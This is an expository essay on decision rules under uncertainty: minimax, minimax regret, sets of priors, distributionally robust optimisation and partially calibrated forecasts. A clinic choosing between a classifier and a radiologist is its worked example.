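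Savage also describes a puzzle in which randomising does help a player who guards against the worst case. Of three numbered coins, either two are pennies and one is a dime, or two are dimes and one is a penny. The player has to say whether the odd one out is a penny or a dime, and loses 8 for a wrong answer. The player may first look at one coin for a fee of 1. Guessing by tossing a fair coin, without looking, limits the expected loss to 4. Looking at coin number one doesn't help, because it may be the odd one out, and the fee raises the limit to 5. But if the player looks at a coin picked at random and guesses the opposite denomination, the guess is wrong only when that coin is the odd one out. This happens a third of the time, so the expected loss is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67. Savage likens this to statisticians' usual preference for random samples.

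Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *“Dice”-sion–Making Under Uncertainty*, study when random decisions can beat deterministic ones for decision-makers who may judge outcomes by a measure of risk instead of an average. When the probabilities are known, they prove that a deterministic decision is optimal if the risk measure and the set of available decisions are both convex, or if the risk measure never rates a draw between two uncertain outcomes as less risky than both of them. Expected cost has this second property, but some measures that penalise deviations from the mean do not. When the probabilities are themselves uncertain, they show that for any ambiguity-averse risk measure satisfying a mild continuity condition, there is a problem in which some random decision is strictly better than every deterministic one.

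This theorem proves that such problems exist, but many problems are different. For example, if the clinic's radiologist charged more than 20 per scan, the best policy would be to use the classifier every time, so randomising would not help.

### Refusing very unusual cases

Taylor's worry matters most for cases far outside ordinary experience, such as whether to tile the universe with smiley faces. If such a case had nonzero probability in training, the optimal policy sometimes leaves it to the system. We can calculate the cost of forbidding this.

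For a case whose density ratio is above d, the policy uses the system with probability d/w(x). This saves an average of k × p_test(x) × d/w(x) in fees, which equals k × d × p_train(x). Refusing every case with a density ratio above some cutoff t, where t is at least d, therefore adds at most

k × d × (training probability of the cases with w(x) > t)

to the guaranteed cost. For the clinic's children this is 5 × 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.3, which is the difference between 2.7 and 2.4.

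Cases that are more than t times as likely in testing as in training must have a total training probability below 1/t, because their total test probability cannot exceed 1. With a fee of 5 and a d of 1.2, refusing every case that is more than 1,000 times over-represented would add less than 0.006 per scan. So a designer who shares Taylor's worry can forbid the system to handle extreme cases while barely weakening the guarantee. The coin toss matters mainly for moderately unusual cases like the children's scans.

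The minimax policy treats a one-in-five chance of a cost of 20 as equivalent to a certain cost of 4. A person might still object to the coin because a small chance of a disaster is worse than its average cost. Savage notes that the theory assumes a numerical scale on which the person cares about expected values. If the clinic assigns a missed tumour twice the cost of another error, but the missed tumour is more than twice as bad, the clinic should raise that cost before it computes a policy.

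### Deciding after seeing the scan

So far the clinic has chosen its policy before the patient arrives. Suppose that it instead waits for a scan, and then makes the minimax choice for that scan alone. The adversary can now put the whole training budget on the scan in question, making it cost ε/p_train(x). If the clinic uses the classifier with probability π, the worst-case cost of the scan is

π × ε/p_train(x) + (1 − π) × k.

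This is a straight line in π, so a coin toss can no longer lower the cost. The clinic should use the classifier if ε/p_train(x) is below k and ask the radiologist if it is above. In the example, the classifier's largest possible cost is about 1.43 for an adult without an implant, 4 for an adult with one and 20 for a child. With a fee of 5, the clinic uses the classifier for adults and never for children. Judged in advance, this policy guarantees a cost of at most 2.7 instead of 2.4.

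The rule depends only on how rare the case was in training, so it is no less strict when the clinic's patients are exactly like the hospital's. It also becomes stricter as we describe cases in more detail. If the audit had distinguished 10,000 equally common kinds of scan, any one of them could cost 10,000, and the clinic would always ask the radiologist. On a continuous space, every exact case has training probability zero, so the rule always abstains. By contrast, the policy chosen in advance doesn't change if we divide a kind of scan into finer kinds with the same density ratio.

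Waiting never makes the clinic more willing to use the classifier. The waiting rule accepts a case only if its training probability is above ε/k. An accepted case and those with higher density ratios therefore make up more than ε/k of the training distribution, so d can't be below the accepted case's ratio, and the advance policy also accepts that case in full.

### Time inconsistency

Planning ahead and deciding on the spot can give different answers in many problems where the decision-maker has a set of possible probability distributions. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives a simple example. An agent has to predict whether Y will be 0 or 1 and loses 1 if it is wrong. It knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, it sees another quantity X, also 0 or 1, but it knows nothing about how X and Y are related.

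If the agent chooses its rule before seeing X, the minimax choice is to always predict 1, for an expected loss of 1/3. Once it has seen X, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so the minimax choice is to toss a fair coin, for an expected loss of 1/2. This happens whether X is 0 or 1, so the agent knows in advance that it will change its mind. This is called time inconsistency, and Grünwald and Halpern note that it can't arise for an agent with a single probability distribution.

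They explain the apparent inconsistency by imagining a bookie who chooses the distribution. In one game, the bookie chooses before X appears, and the minimax strategy is always to predict 1. In another, the bookie chooses after seeing X, and the minimax strategy is to toss the coin. Within each game, the right strategy is the same before and after the agent sees X, so they conclude that the apparent inconsistency comes from comparing two different games. Learning X can even leave the agent worse off in the game where the bookie learns it too, because the information may be more useful to the bookie.

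The classifier's weaknesses were settled when the hospital trained it, before any of the clinic's patients arrived, and they don't change in response to the next scan. This resembles the game in which the bookie chooses first, so the clinic should choose a policy in advance and keep to it.

A member of staff with a child's scan on the screen may find it hard to keep to the policy. Under it, the worst-case expected cost for this scan is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8, whereas asking the radiologist costs 5. The clinic can accept the 8 because a classifier that costs 20 on every child's scan must cost nothing on adults, and most of the patients are adults. That justifies the policy on average over all the scans that might have arrived, but the parents of a particular child could fairly ask for a guarantee about that child alone.

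Grünwald and Halpern also show when the timing does not matter, using a condition that the economists Epstein and Schneider call rectangularity. Roughly, a set of distributions is rectangular if any possible distribution of X can be combined with any possible distribution of Y given each value of X. They prove that if the set is rectangular, every rule that is minimax after the observation is also minimax before it. The converse also holds if every distribution in the set gives every observation positive probability.

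The audit's budget violates the corresponding condition for cost functions, because a higher cost for children leaves less for adults. To make the set of cost functions rectangular, we would have to let all three kinds of scan reach their largest costs at once: 1.43, 4 and 20. The average cost at the hospital would then be 3, three times what the audit allows. Against this larger set, a clinic that plans in advance also sends all the children to the radiologist, and the lowest cost it can guarantee is 0.4 × 1.43 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 5, or about 3.27. Deciding after seeing the scan thus amounts to multiplying the training budget by the number of kinds of scan. With infinitely many kinds, the budget becomes infinite and the clinic always abstains.

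### Wald's criterion

Wald compared decision rules by their risk, which is the expected loss from the final decision plus the expected cost of gathering data. The risk depends on the unknown true state of the world. Given a prior probability distribution over the possible states, Wald would choose the rule with the lowest average risk, called a Bayes solution. But he thought that in many problems no such distribution exists or the decision-maker doesn't know it. In those problems, a rule that minimises the largest possible risk seemed to him, in general, a reasonable choice.

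Wald modelled the problem as a game against Nature, but admitted that we can hardly say Nature wants to maximise our risk. He thought it perhaps not unreasonable to act as if Nature did, since we don't know what Nature will choose. The best argument for the criterion is that its guarantee needs no prior. Two people who disagree completely about where the classifier makes its mistakes can both check that the clinic's cost will not exceed 2.4 if the audit is right, and that no other policy guarantees a lower cost.

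Wald showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax rule is also a Bayes solution for the least favourable prior, which is the prior for which the best reply has the highest average risk. For the clinic, one such prior is certainty that the costs are (0, 3, 5). Using the classifier for all adults and a fifth of the children is one of many best replies to these costs, and the only one that also guarantees 2.4.

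### Minimax regret

Savage thought the criterion was defensible only if loss was redefined as the difference between what the decision-maker gets and what they would have got by acting with full knowledge of the true state. Others call this regret, a word Savage avoided because he found it too emotional and because it suggests that the person eventually learns of the loss. The minimax regret rule chooses the act whose largest possible regret is smallest.

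Savage supports the change with an example from Hodges and Lehmann. A person sees n tosses of a coin with an unknown probability of heads, then states a probability q of heads on the next toss. The fine is (1 − q)² for heads and q² for tails. Minimising the worst-case expected fine means always stating 1/2, even after a million tosses that all came up heads, because the fine for stating 1/2 is always exactly 1/4, while any other statement has an expected fine above 1/4 if the coin is fair. Regret subtracts the unavoidable part of the expected fine, which leaves the squared difference between q and the true probability. The minimax regret rule does use the tosses, and its largest expected regret is 1/(4(1 + √n)²), or about 0.002 after 100 tosses.

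Minimax regret and Wald's criterion give the clinic similar policies. An adult's scan can cost at most 4, which is less than the fee of 5, so using the classifier for adults causes no regret. Suppose the clinic uses it for a fraction π of the children. If children's scans cost 20, each use of the classifier wastes 15, and the regret is 0.3 × 15 × π = 4.5π. If they cost nothing, each fee wastes 5, and the regret is 1.5(1 − π). The two are equal at π = 0.25, where the largest regret is 1.125. So under minimax regret the clinic uses the classifier for a quarter of the children, compared with a fifth under Wald's criterion. The clinic's forecast that 30% of its patients will be children doesn't affect the quarter, because it multiplies both regrets.

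The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out an awkward property of minimax regret: a new option can change the choice between the old ones even if nobody takes it. Suppose a company offers the clinic a second classifier for children, whose cost per scan falls steadily from 25 to 0 as the first classifier's cost rises from 0 to 20. If the first classifier costs 20, the clinic could now have paid nothing by using the second, so the regret is 20 for using the first classifier and 5 for asking the radiologist. The minimax regret policy now sends every child to the radiologist and uses neither classifier, although before the offer it used the first for a quarter of the children. Under Wald's criterion, the clinic would ignore the offer and keep using the first classifier for a fifth of the children.

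Savage agreed that this would be absurd if the rule were meant to find the best act, and compared it to choosing duck over chicken only because the butcher also sells goose. But he regarded the rule as a rule of thumb, and thought the behaviour natural for a group. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose was available. Ranking acts by their worst-case cost avoids the problem, but Savage objected that it breaks the sure-thing principle, under which a comparison of two acts should ignore any circumstances in which they have the same consequences.

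### Sets of priors

Wald gave little argument for minimax, and Savage knew of no published argument for it that avoided personal probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences. They begin with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and urn B holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on urn A, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability distribution fits these preferences, because red and black would both need a probability below one half in urn B.

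Gilboa and Schmeidler suppose that such a person has a set of priors and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. Two of their axioms distinguish this person from an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Certainty-independence requires that a preference between two acts survive when both are mixed with the same constant outcome. The usual independence axiom requires this for a mixture with any act, which rules out any gain from hedging. Uncertainty aversion requires that a person who is indifferent between two acts like a mixture of them at least as much as either. Someone who doesn't care which colour to bet on in urn B can toss a fair coin to choose the colour. The chance of winning is then exactly one half, whatever the urn contains, and the clinic's coin toss is a hedge of the same kind.

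Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy these two axioms and some standard ones exactly when the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a closed, convex set of priors. If the set contains all the distributions possible in a statistical problem, this is Wald's criterion applied to the cost itself. They state explicitly that it is not Savage's minimax regret.

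The axioms don't determine how large the set should be. A person whose set contains one prior is an ordinary Bayesian, while one whose set contains every belief consistent with the audit follows Taylor's policy. The clinic might choose a set between these two, ruling out an expected cost above 4 for a child's scan, perhaps because it has seen the classifier used on children elsewhere. Under the same criterion, it would then use the classifier for everyone, with a guaranteed cost of 2.16. Much of the apparent caution therefore comes from the choice of set.

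Only some decisions depend on this caution. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls it objectively rational to choose one act over another if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. It calls the choice subjectively rational if the act's lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the other's. At the clinic, using the classifier for adults is objectively rational, because no cost function that satisfies the audit makes an adult's scan cost more than 4. For children, the better choice depends on the prior, so the clinic needs a further principle, such as Wald's, to decide.

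### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian clinic would estimate the classifier's expected cost on each kind of scan and ask the radiologist only where this is above 5. If it has no reason to suspect one kind more than another, it might expect a cost of 1 for every scan, in line with the audit, and so always use the classifier. It would send the children's scans to the radiologist only if it believed that these scans, 5% of those audited, accounted for more than a quarter of the total cost.

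The table compares the policies. They all use the classifier for every adult and differ only in how often they use it for children.

| How the clinic decides | Use for children | Cost if every scan costs 1 | Worst-case cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's minimax, in advance | 0.2 | 1.96 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Minimax regret, in advance | 0.25 | 1.90 | 2.625 | 1.125 |
| Minimax, after seeing the scan | 0 | 2.20 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
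| Bayesian who expects a cost of 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |

If the Bayesian clinic's expectation is right, Wald's criterion nearly doubles the cost, from 1 to 1.96. If the mistakes are all on children's scans, the Bayesian clinic's cost is 6, whereas Wald's criterion would have limited it to 2.4. A clinic can weigh these possibilities by assigning probability q to the second and 1 − q to the first. It then expects a child's scan to cost 1 + 19q, so it should ask the radiologist once q is above about 21%.

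The Bayesian approach also removes the two difficulties described earlier, because a Bayesian never needs to toss a coin and makes the same choice before and after seeing the scan. Savage derived personal probabilities from postulates about consistent preference, including the sure-thing principle, and the 1972 preface to the book calls minimax rules ill-founded. But a Bayesian has to supply the prior, and Savage acknowledged that many judgments of probability are vague. A clinic that says it expects a cost of 1 for children may have no idea what the cost will be, and the policy of always using the classifier would then rest on a number the clinic doesn't believe.

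### Is the minimax policy too cautious?

Grünwald and Halpern think people exaggerate how pessimistic minimax is. They point out that the minimax solution often coincides with the Bayes solution for a maximum-entropy prior, roughly the most spread-out prior that fits the known facts, and few people would call that prior pessimistic. This defence is weaker for the clinic's problem, because the least favourable prior there puts the mistakes on whichever scans are most over-represented, and so depends on who visits the clinic.

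Suppose that another clinic buys the same classifier with the same audit, but 90% of its patients are adults without implants and the other two groups make up 5% each. Adults without implants are now the most over-represented group, and the least favourable costs become (1.43, 0, 0). Children's scans therefore have a cost of 0, compared with 5 at the original clinic. Nobody could sensibly believe both about one classifier, so a Bayesian can object that the policy reflects no consistent view of how the classifier works. The reply is that each clinic wants a guarantee, and the costs (0, 3, 5) are used only to prove that no better guarantee exists.

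A minimax method can also improve the worst case only slightly while doing worse in most other cases. Savage retells an example by Herman Rubin in which a person estimates a coin's probability of heads and the loss is the squared error. The usual estimate is the fraction of heads, and the minimax estimate is slightly closer to 1/2. After 100,000 tosses, the usual estimate's largest expected loss is only about 0.6% higher than the minimax estimate's. But the usual estimate does better whenever the true probability is at least 0.04 away from 1/2, and it makes no error if the coin always lands heads. Most people would choose the usual estimate. Savage took the example as proof that minimax is at best a rule of thumb.

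Savage did describe the rule of thumb as attractive when the largest loss under the minimax act is small compared with what the alternatives could lose, and the states in which they lose so much are not nearly incredible. If a friend offers a confident tip, one can then reply that the friend's plan has no such limit on its losses. At the clinic, the gap is large, with a largest regret of 1.125 under the minimax regret policy and 4.5 if it always uses the classifier. It is less clear whether the dangerous state is credible, because a child's scan could cost 20 only if the classifier made no costly mistakes on the adults, who were 95% of the audit.

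Minimax can be paralysing when applied to everything unknown. Savage imagines a manufacturer of paper napkins deciding how much to spend on quality control without knowing how the public will react to napkin quality. If the manufacturer strictly applied minimax to the public's reaction as well, it would have to leave the napkin business. Savage thought that, in practice, manufacturers use personal judgment about the public and more objective methods, such as minimax, for the product, and that almost every serious application of statistics has a similar division. Taylor's problem has the same division, because minimax is applied to the classifier's mistakes but not to the forecast of which patients will come.

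## Expectation constraints as sets of possible distributions

The clinic has a forecast of which patients will come and one average describing the classifier's mistakes. Distributionally robust optimisation is a general method from operations research for decisions of this kind. The decision-maker considers all the probability distributions that fit the known facts and chooses the option that does best under the worst of them.

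Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, place the method between two older ones. In stochastic programming, the decision-maker trusts one probability distribution and minimises the expected loss. In robust optimisation, the decision-maker uses no probabilities and minimises the largest loss over a set of possible outcomes. Distributionally robust optimisation uses a set 𝒫 of possible probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, and solves

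min over a of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(a, Z)],

where a is the decision, Z is the uncertain outcome and ℓ is the loss. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's criterion with losses in place of utilities.

Moment constraints, which are conditions on the expectations of stated functions, can specify an ambiguity set. The set contains every distribution that meets the conditions, whatever its shape. An example is the set of all distributions of a shop's daily demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

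### The clinic's ambiguity set

To put the clinic's problem in this form, let the outcome Z be a pair (x, l), where x is the kind of scan that arrives and l is the loss from relying on the classifier for it. Losses can't be negative. A distribution P of such pairs belongs to the clinic's ambiguity set if it meets two conditions:

- each kind of scan x has probability p_test(x);
- E_P[l/w(x)] ≤ ε.

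The first condition is the clinic's forecast. The second is the hospital's audit, restated for the clinic's mix of patients. Since 1/w(x) is p_train(x)/p_test(x), the weight undoes the change in the mix. A child's scan is six times as common at the clinic as at the second hospital, so each unit of loss on it counts as only a sixth of a unit against the budget. If c(x) is the average loss on scans of kind x, the second condition becomes

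0.7 c(adult, no implant) + 0.25 c(adult, implant) + 0.05 c(child) ≤ 1,

which contains the hospital's shares again.

The conditions do not specify how losses are distributed within each kind of scan. If children's scans have an average loss of 5, each might have a loss of 5, or one in a hundred might have a loss of 500 and the rest none. The clinic's loss on a pair is π(x)l + (1 − π(x))k, which is linear in l, so its expectation depends on the losses only through their average, c(x). The worst case over this ambiguity set therefore equals the worst case over Taylor's cost functions.

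### The dual problem

We can bound the worst case without searching through every distribution in the ambiguity set, which is impractical. We look for a function that is never below the loss and whose expectation has an upper bound set by the moment constraints. That bound also applies to the expected loss under every distribution in the set. The dual problem is to find the lowest such bound.

For the clinic, the covering function consists of one straight line for each kind of scan. The line has a height b(x) at zero loss and a slope d/w(x), and it must satisfy

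b(x) + d·l/w(x) ≥ π(x)l + (1 − π(x))k for every l ≥ 0.

If d ≥ 0, the two conditions on P imply that the expectation of the left-hand side is at most E_test[b(x)] + dε. At l = 0, the inequality requires b(x) to be at least (1 − π(x))k, the expected fee. For very large l, it requires d/w(x) to be at least π(x). We therefore get the lowest bound by setting b(x) to the expected fee and d to the smallest value that satisfies π(x)w(x) ≤ d for every x.

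The audit is one inequality, so it contributes one multiplier, which is again d. The heights b(x) are the multipliers on the forecast, and they add nothing new because they equal the fees. If we let the clinic choose π and d together, the whole problem becomes a linear program:

minimise k·E_test[1 − π(x)] + dε, where 0 ≤ π(x) ≤ 1 and π(x)w(x) ≤ d for every x.

Its solution is Taylor's rule, with the value of d that we found earlier.

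The lines also show where the adversary uses the budget. Under the clinic's optimal policy, with a fee of 5 and d = 1.2, the loss on a child's scan is 4 + 0.2l, and the covering line is the same. For an adult with an implant, both lines are l. For an adult without one, the loss is l but the covering line is 2.1l, so they meet only at zero. An adversary reaches the bound only at losses where the lines meet, so to reach it, the adversary has to use the whole budget on children and adults with implants.

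Each further fact about averages adds a constraint and a multiplier. For example, we saw that the guaranteed cost falls to 2.16 if the clinic also knows that a child's scan costs at most 4 on average. That figure equals 1.2 × 1 + 0.24 × 4, where 1.2 is the multiplier on the audit and 0.24 is the one on the new limit. Evidence that lowered the limit from 4 to 3 would lower the guaranteed cost by 0.24.

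The dual always gives a valid upper bound, but the bound may be higher than the true worst case. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the two are equal for a moment-constrained set under three conditions. The expected loss must never be minus infinity. The permitted values of the moments must form a convex, closed and bounded set. At least one of these values must lie inside the range of moments that distributions can have, not on its edge. These conditions are sufficient but not all necessary, since other results do not require boundedness.

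The clinic's problem meets these conditions, because losses are non-negative and an audit average strictly between 0 and 1 lies inside the range of possible values. A budget of exactly zero would be on the edge of that range, where the bound can fail. In Dudley's example of two bell curves, a zero budget means the system makes no costly mistakes, so always relying on it has zero cost. But the density ratio w(x) has no upper limit, so no d satisfies w(x) ≤ d for every x, and the dual gives no finite bound.

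### Markov's inequality and Scarf's bound

Some well-known inequalities, such as Markov's, are solutions to moment problems. If a non-negative quantity Z has mean μ, the probability that Z is at least τ is at most μ/τ. To derive this bound, we maximise that probability over all distributions on the non-negative numbers with mean μ. The covering line z/τ is never negative on this range and is at least 1 wherever z is at least τ, so its expectation, μ/τ, is an upper bound on the probability. If μ is no larger than τ, a distribution with probability μ/τ at τ and the rest at zero attains the bound, so the mean alone cannot give a tighter one.

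The audit bounds the mean loss at 1, so the inequality implies that at most 5% of the hospital's scans can have a loss of 20 or more. In the worst case, exactly 5% have a loss of 20 and the rest have no loss. The adversary chooses this distribution against a clinic that always uses the classifier.

Herbert Scarf took up a problem with two moments in 1958, in a study that Kuhn and colleagues describe as widely regarded as the first on distributionally robust optimisation. A newsagent has to order papers before knowing the day's demand Z, and knows only its mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the newsagent orders q papers, the unmet demand is max(0, Z − q). Scarf found that its largest possible expectation is

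½[√(σ² + (q − μ)²) − (q − μ)].

With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and an order of 110 papers, this is 6.18.

The proof works like the clinic's, but uses a parabola instead of a line because the newsagent also knows the variance. In the example, the parabola (z − 87.6)²/89.4 is never below max(0, z − 110), and touches it at 87.6 and 132.4. The mean and variance of demand determine the parabola's expectation, which is 6.18, so the expectation of max(0, z − 110) is at most 6.18. A distribution that puts probability 0.72 on a demand of 87.6 and 0.28 on a demand of 132.4 has the right mean and variance and attains this bound.

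Nobody expects demand to take only two values. If it followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the expected shortage would be about 3.96. The two worst-case values also change with the order, and would be 91.7 and 148.3 if the newsagent ordered 120 papers. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the formula therefore doesn't reduce the newsagent's problem to planning for a single fixed distribution.

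Scarf's bound has a use at the clinic too, because the radiologist's fees in Taylor's expression, k·E_train[max(0, w(x) − d)], have the same form as unmet demand, with the density ratio as the demand and d as the order. Kuhn and colleagues use the bound to show that if a quantity has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of its worst fraction β is at most

μ + σ√((1 − β)/β).

The guaranteed cost at the clinic is ε times such an average, taken over the top ε/k = 20% of density ratios among the hospital's scans. The ratios have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.18, so the formula gives 1 + 1.18 × 2, or about 3.36, compared with the exact value of 2.4. A clinic that knew only the standard deviation could therefore be sure the classifier was worth having when the radiologist charged 5.

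### Moments estimated from data

Scarf's newsagent knows the mean and variance exactly, but a real one would have to estimate them. In the history that Kuhn and colleagues give, El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry allowed for this in 2003 by replacing the exact moments with lower and upper limits. Delage and Ye proposed a set in 2010 that ties the limits to the quality of the estimates. For a single quantity with estimated mean m and estimated variance s², the set contains every distribution that satisfies

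(E[Z] − m)² ≤ γ₁s² and E[(Z − m)²] ≤ γ₂s².

With several uncertain quantities, the first condition keeps the vector of means within an ellipsoid around the estimate, and the second limits the matrix of second moments. Delage and Ye showed that if the estimates come from independent observations, one can choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the true distribution lies in the set with any desired confidence.

Suppose the newsagent's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 20 are estimates, with γ₁ = 0.01 and γ₂ = 1.1. The true mean can then be up to 102, and the average squared distance from 100 can be up to 440 instead of 400. For an order of 110, the expected shortage is largest when both are at their upper limits, and this maximum rises from 6.18 to 7.18. The clinic's training budget likewise includes a margin for sampling error to allow for errors in its estimates.

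Constraining more moments describes the distribution more closely but makes the computation harder. Problems with constraints on the mean and variance are often tractable, but Kuhn and colleagues note that constraints on higher moments generally lead to NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

Researchers have also found exact solutions for more objectives. *Extreme-Case Distorted Utility under Moment Ambiguity* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mean and variance fixed but lets the decision-maker give extra weight to bad outcomes, and allows payoffs whose slope jumps, such as a capped bonus. The worst-case distribution may then be continuous, whereas in the classical problems it is typically concentrated on a few points. The paper applies the method to deciding how much computing capacity to reserve for a generative AI service.

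### Balls around a reference distribution

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, find it curious to assume that a decision-maker knows certain moments exactly and nothing else. A decision-maker needs data to know the moments, and that data would also give other information about the distribution. They also cite a finding that orders based on Scarf's two-point distribution do poorly under more likely demand distributions. Kuhn and colleagues add that very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment-constrained set always includes some implausible ones, however much data there is.

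The usual alternative is a ball, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance of a reference distribution, such as the distribution of past data. As data accumulate, the decision-maker can shrink the radius until only the reference distribution remains. The ball's contents also depend on how we measure distance.

A divergence ball is defined by comparing the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome. Every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball around past data gives zero probability to outcomes missing from the data. A Wasserstein ball is instead defined by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

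Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the difference with the brightness of pixels in three images. These are a photograph, a low-contrast copy of it that serves as the reference, and an image too dark to show much detail. Measured from the reference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 5.05 for the true photograph and 2.33 for the dark image, so any ball that includes the true photograph also includes the dark image. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0, so a ball can include the true photograph and exclude the dark image. The divergence ranks them wrongly because it does not account for a brightness of 100 being closer to 101 than to 200.

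A Wasserstein ball also has a dual with a single multiplier. For a radius θ, Gao and Kleywegt prove under very general conditions that the largest expected loss equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of λθ + E_ref[max over z of (ℓ(z) − λ·distance(z, Z))].

Here E_ref is the average over the reference distribution, and λ is the penalty for moving one unit of probability by one unit of distance. For each past observation Z, the adversary moves its probability to the outcome z with the largest gain after subtracting λ times the distance from Z to z.

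In a typical problem with a ball, the decision-maker knows the loss from each outcome but doubts the probabilities, whereas the clinic trusts the probabilities of the different kinds of scan but doesn't know the losses. The clinic's moment constraint also describes its knowledge accurately if the hospital reported only an average. But the objection has some force against the hospital, which has the individual results. If the hospital published separate averages for children and adults, the clinic could exclude many cost functions it now has to guard against.

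### Forecasts that are right on average

A decision-maker may have forecasts with a guarantee instead of an average loss. Suppose a second program estimates, for each scan, the chance that the classifier will make a mistake. A mistake costs 20 and the radiologist charges 5, so if the forecasts are right, the clinic should ask the radiologist whenever the chance of a mistake is above 25%. For simplicity, suppose the forecast is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, each equally often.

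The forecasts are fully calibrated if each value is correct on average, so that, for example, the classifier makes mistakes on 10% of the scans with a forecast of 10%. Trusting fully calibrated forecasts is the best policy that depends only on the forecast. But full calibration is hard to achieve. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that when a forecast covers many outcomes at once, the data needed to calibrate it without losing accuracy grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

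They study a weaker guarantee called ℋ-calibration. Let f(X) be the forecast and let Y be the outcome, here 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Choose a collection ℋ of test functions h, each of which assigns a number to every possible forecast. The forecasts are ℋ-calibrated if

E[h(f(X))·(Y − f(X))] = 0 for every h in ℋ.

Each test function in ℋ adds a moment constraint. If ℋ contains only the constant function 1, the forecasts must be right on average over all scans. If it contains every function, they must be fully calibrated.

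The decision-maker doesn't know the true mistake rate r(v) among scans with forecast v. The ambiguity set contains every function r that satisfies the constraints, and the decision-maker wants the policy with the lowest worst-case cost over this set.

#### The saddle-point theorem

Kiyani and colleagues solve this problem when ℋ consists of all combinations of finitely many functions h₁, …, h_k and the expected loss is linear in the outcome. They prove that there are multipliers λ₁, …, λ_k, one for each test function, that determine the worst-case rates. For each forecast v, the worst-case rate is the number p that maximises

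(lowest expected cost if the mistake rate is p) − p·(λ₁h₁(v) + … + λ_kh_k(v)).

In the example, the lowest expected cost is the smaller of 20p and 5. The term containing the multipliers penalises the adversary for raising the mistake rate, just as d penalises it for using the training budget. With more than one outcome, p and the multipliers become vectors.

The robust policy is a best reply to these worst-case rates, so the decision-maker still acts on a forecast, though an adjusted one. As with the clinic's children, several actions may be equally good replies to the worst case, and not all of them give the guarantee.

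If the forecasts are right only on average over all scans, the adjusted forecast in the example is 32.5% for every scan. The individual forecasts are then useless to a cautious clinic, which should always ask the radiologist, at a cost of 5. If it used the classifier for scans with forecasts of 10% and 20%, the true mistake rate could be 65% on those scans and zero on the others, and its average cost would then be 9.

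#### When trusting the forecast is optimal

A few well-chosen tests are enough to make the forecasts trustworthy. Decision calibration uses one test function for each action, which equals 1 for forecasts that favour that action and 0 for the others. In the example, it requires the mistake rate to average 15% over the scans with forecasts of 10% or 20%, and 50% over the scans with forecasts of 40% or 60%.

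A clinic that trusts these forecasts uses the classifier for the first group and asks the radiologist about the second. Its average cost is 0.5 × 0.15 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. An adversary can rearrange mistakes within each group, for example by making the true rate 30% where the forecast is 10% and zero where it is 20%. But the clinic treats all scans in a group alike, so the rearrangement doesn't affect its cost. The adversary can also make every forecast exactly right, and then no policy costs less than 4. Trusting the forecasts guarantees an average cost of 4, so it is minimax optimal.

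Kiyani and colleagues prove this for any finite set of actions. They also prove that once the forecasts pass the tests for decision calibration, a cautious decision-maker has no reason to adjust them, whatever further tests the forecasts also pass. One set of forecasts can serve several users if it passes the tests for each. A clinic whose radiologist charges 3 would ask the radiologist whenever the forecast was above 15%, so it would need the average to be right on each side of 15% instead of 25%.

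Trusting the forecasts is minimax optimal, but another policy may do better under the actual distribution. In the rearrangement above, the clinic would have a lower average cost, 3.75, if it used the classifier only where the forecast is 20%. But it would have to know about the rearrangement to choose that policy, and decision calibration doesn't provide that information.

#### Two experiments

If a neural network has a linear last layer and is trained until small changes to that layer no longer reduce the average squared error, its forecasts satisfy E[f(X)·(Y − f(X))] = 0 without a separate calibration step. This is ℋ-calibration with the test function h(v) = v. Kiyani and colleagues compare a policy that treats these forecasts as correct with the robust policy for this single constraint.

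In the first experiment, a network forecasts daily bicycle rentals, and the decision-maker sets capacity at 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times a standard level. In the second, a network forecasts house values in California, and the decision-maker invests at a level of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. The outcome y ranges from 0 to 1 in both. The payoff from action a is 0.9ay minus a cost that rises with a.

The table gives the average payoffs on ordinary test data and on two adversarial versions of it. In the adversarial versions, Kiyani and colleagues altered the outcomes to harm one of the policies as much as the constraint allows.

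| Test outcomes | Bicycles, trusting | Bicycles, robust | Houses, trusting | Houses, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst for the robust policy | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst for the trusting policy | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

On ordinary data, the robust policy gives up about 2% of the payoff for bicycles and 4% for houses. Against the outcomes that are worst for the trusting policy, it gains about 5% and 7%. These results agree with the theorem, but the altered outcomes are artificial, so the experiments don't show how often a real change in the data would make the robust policy worthwhile.

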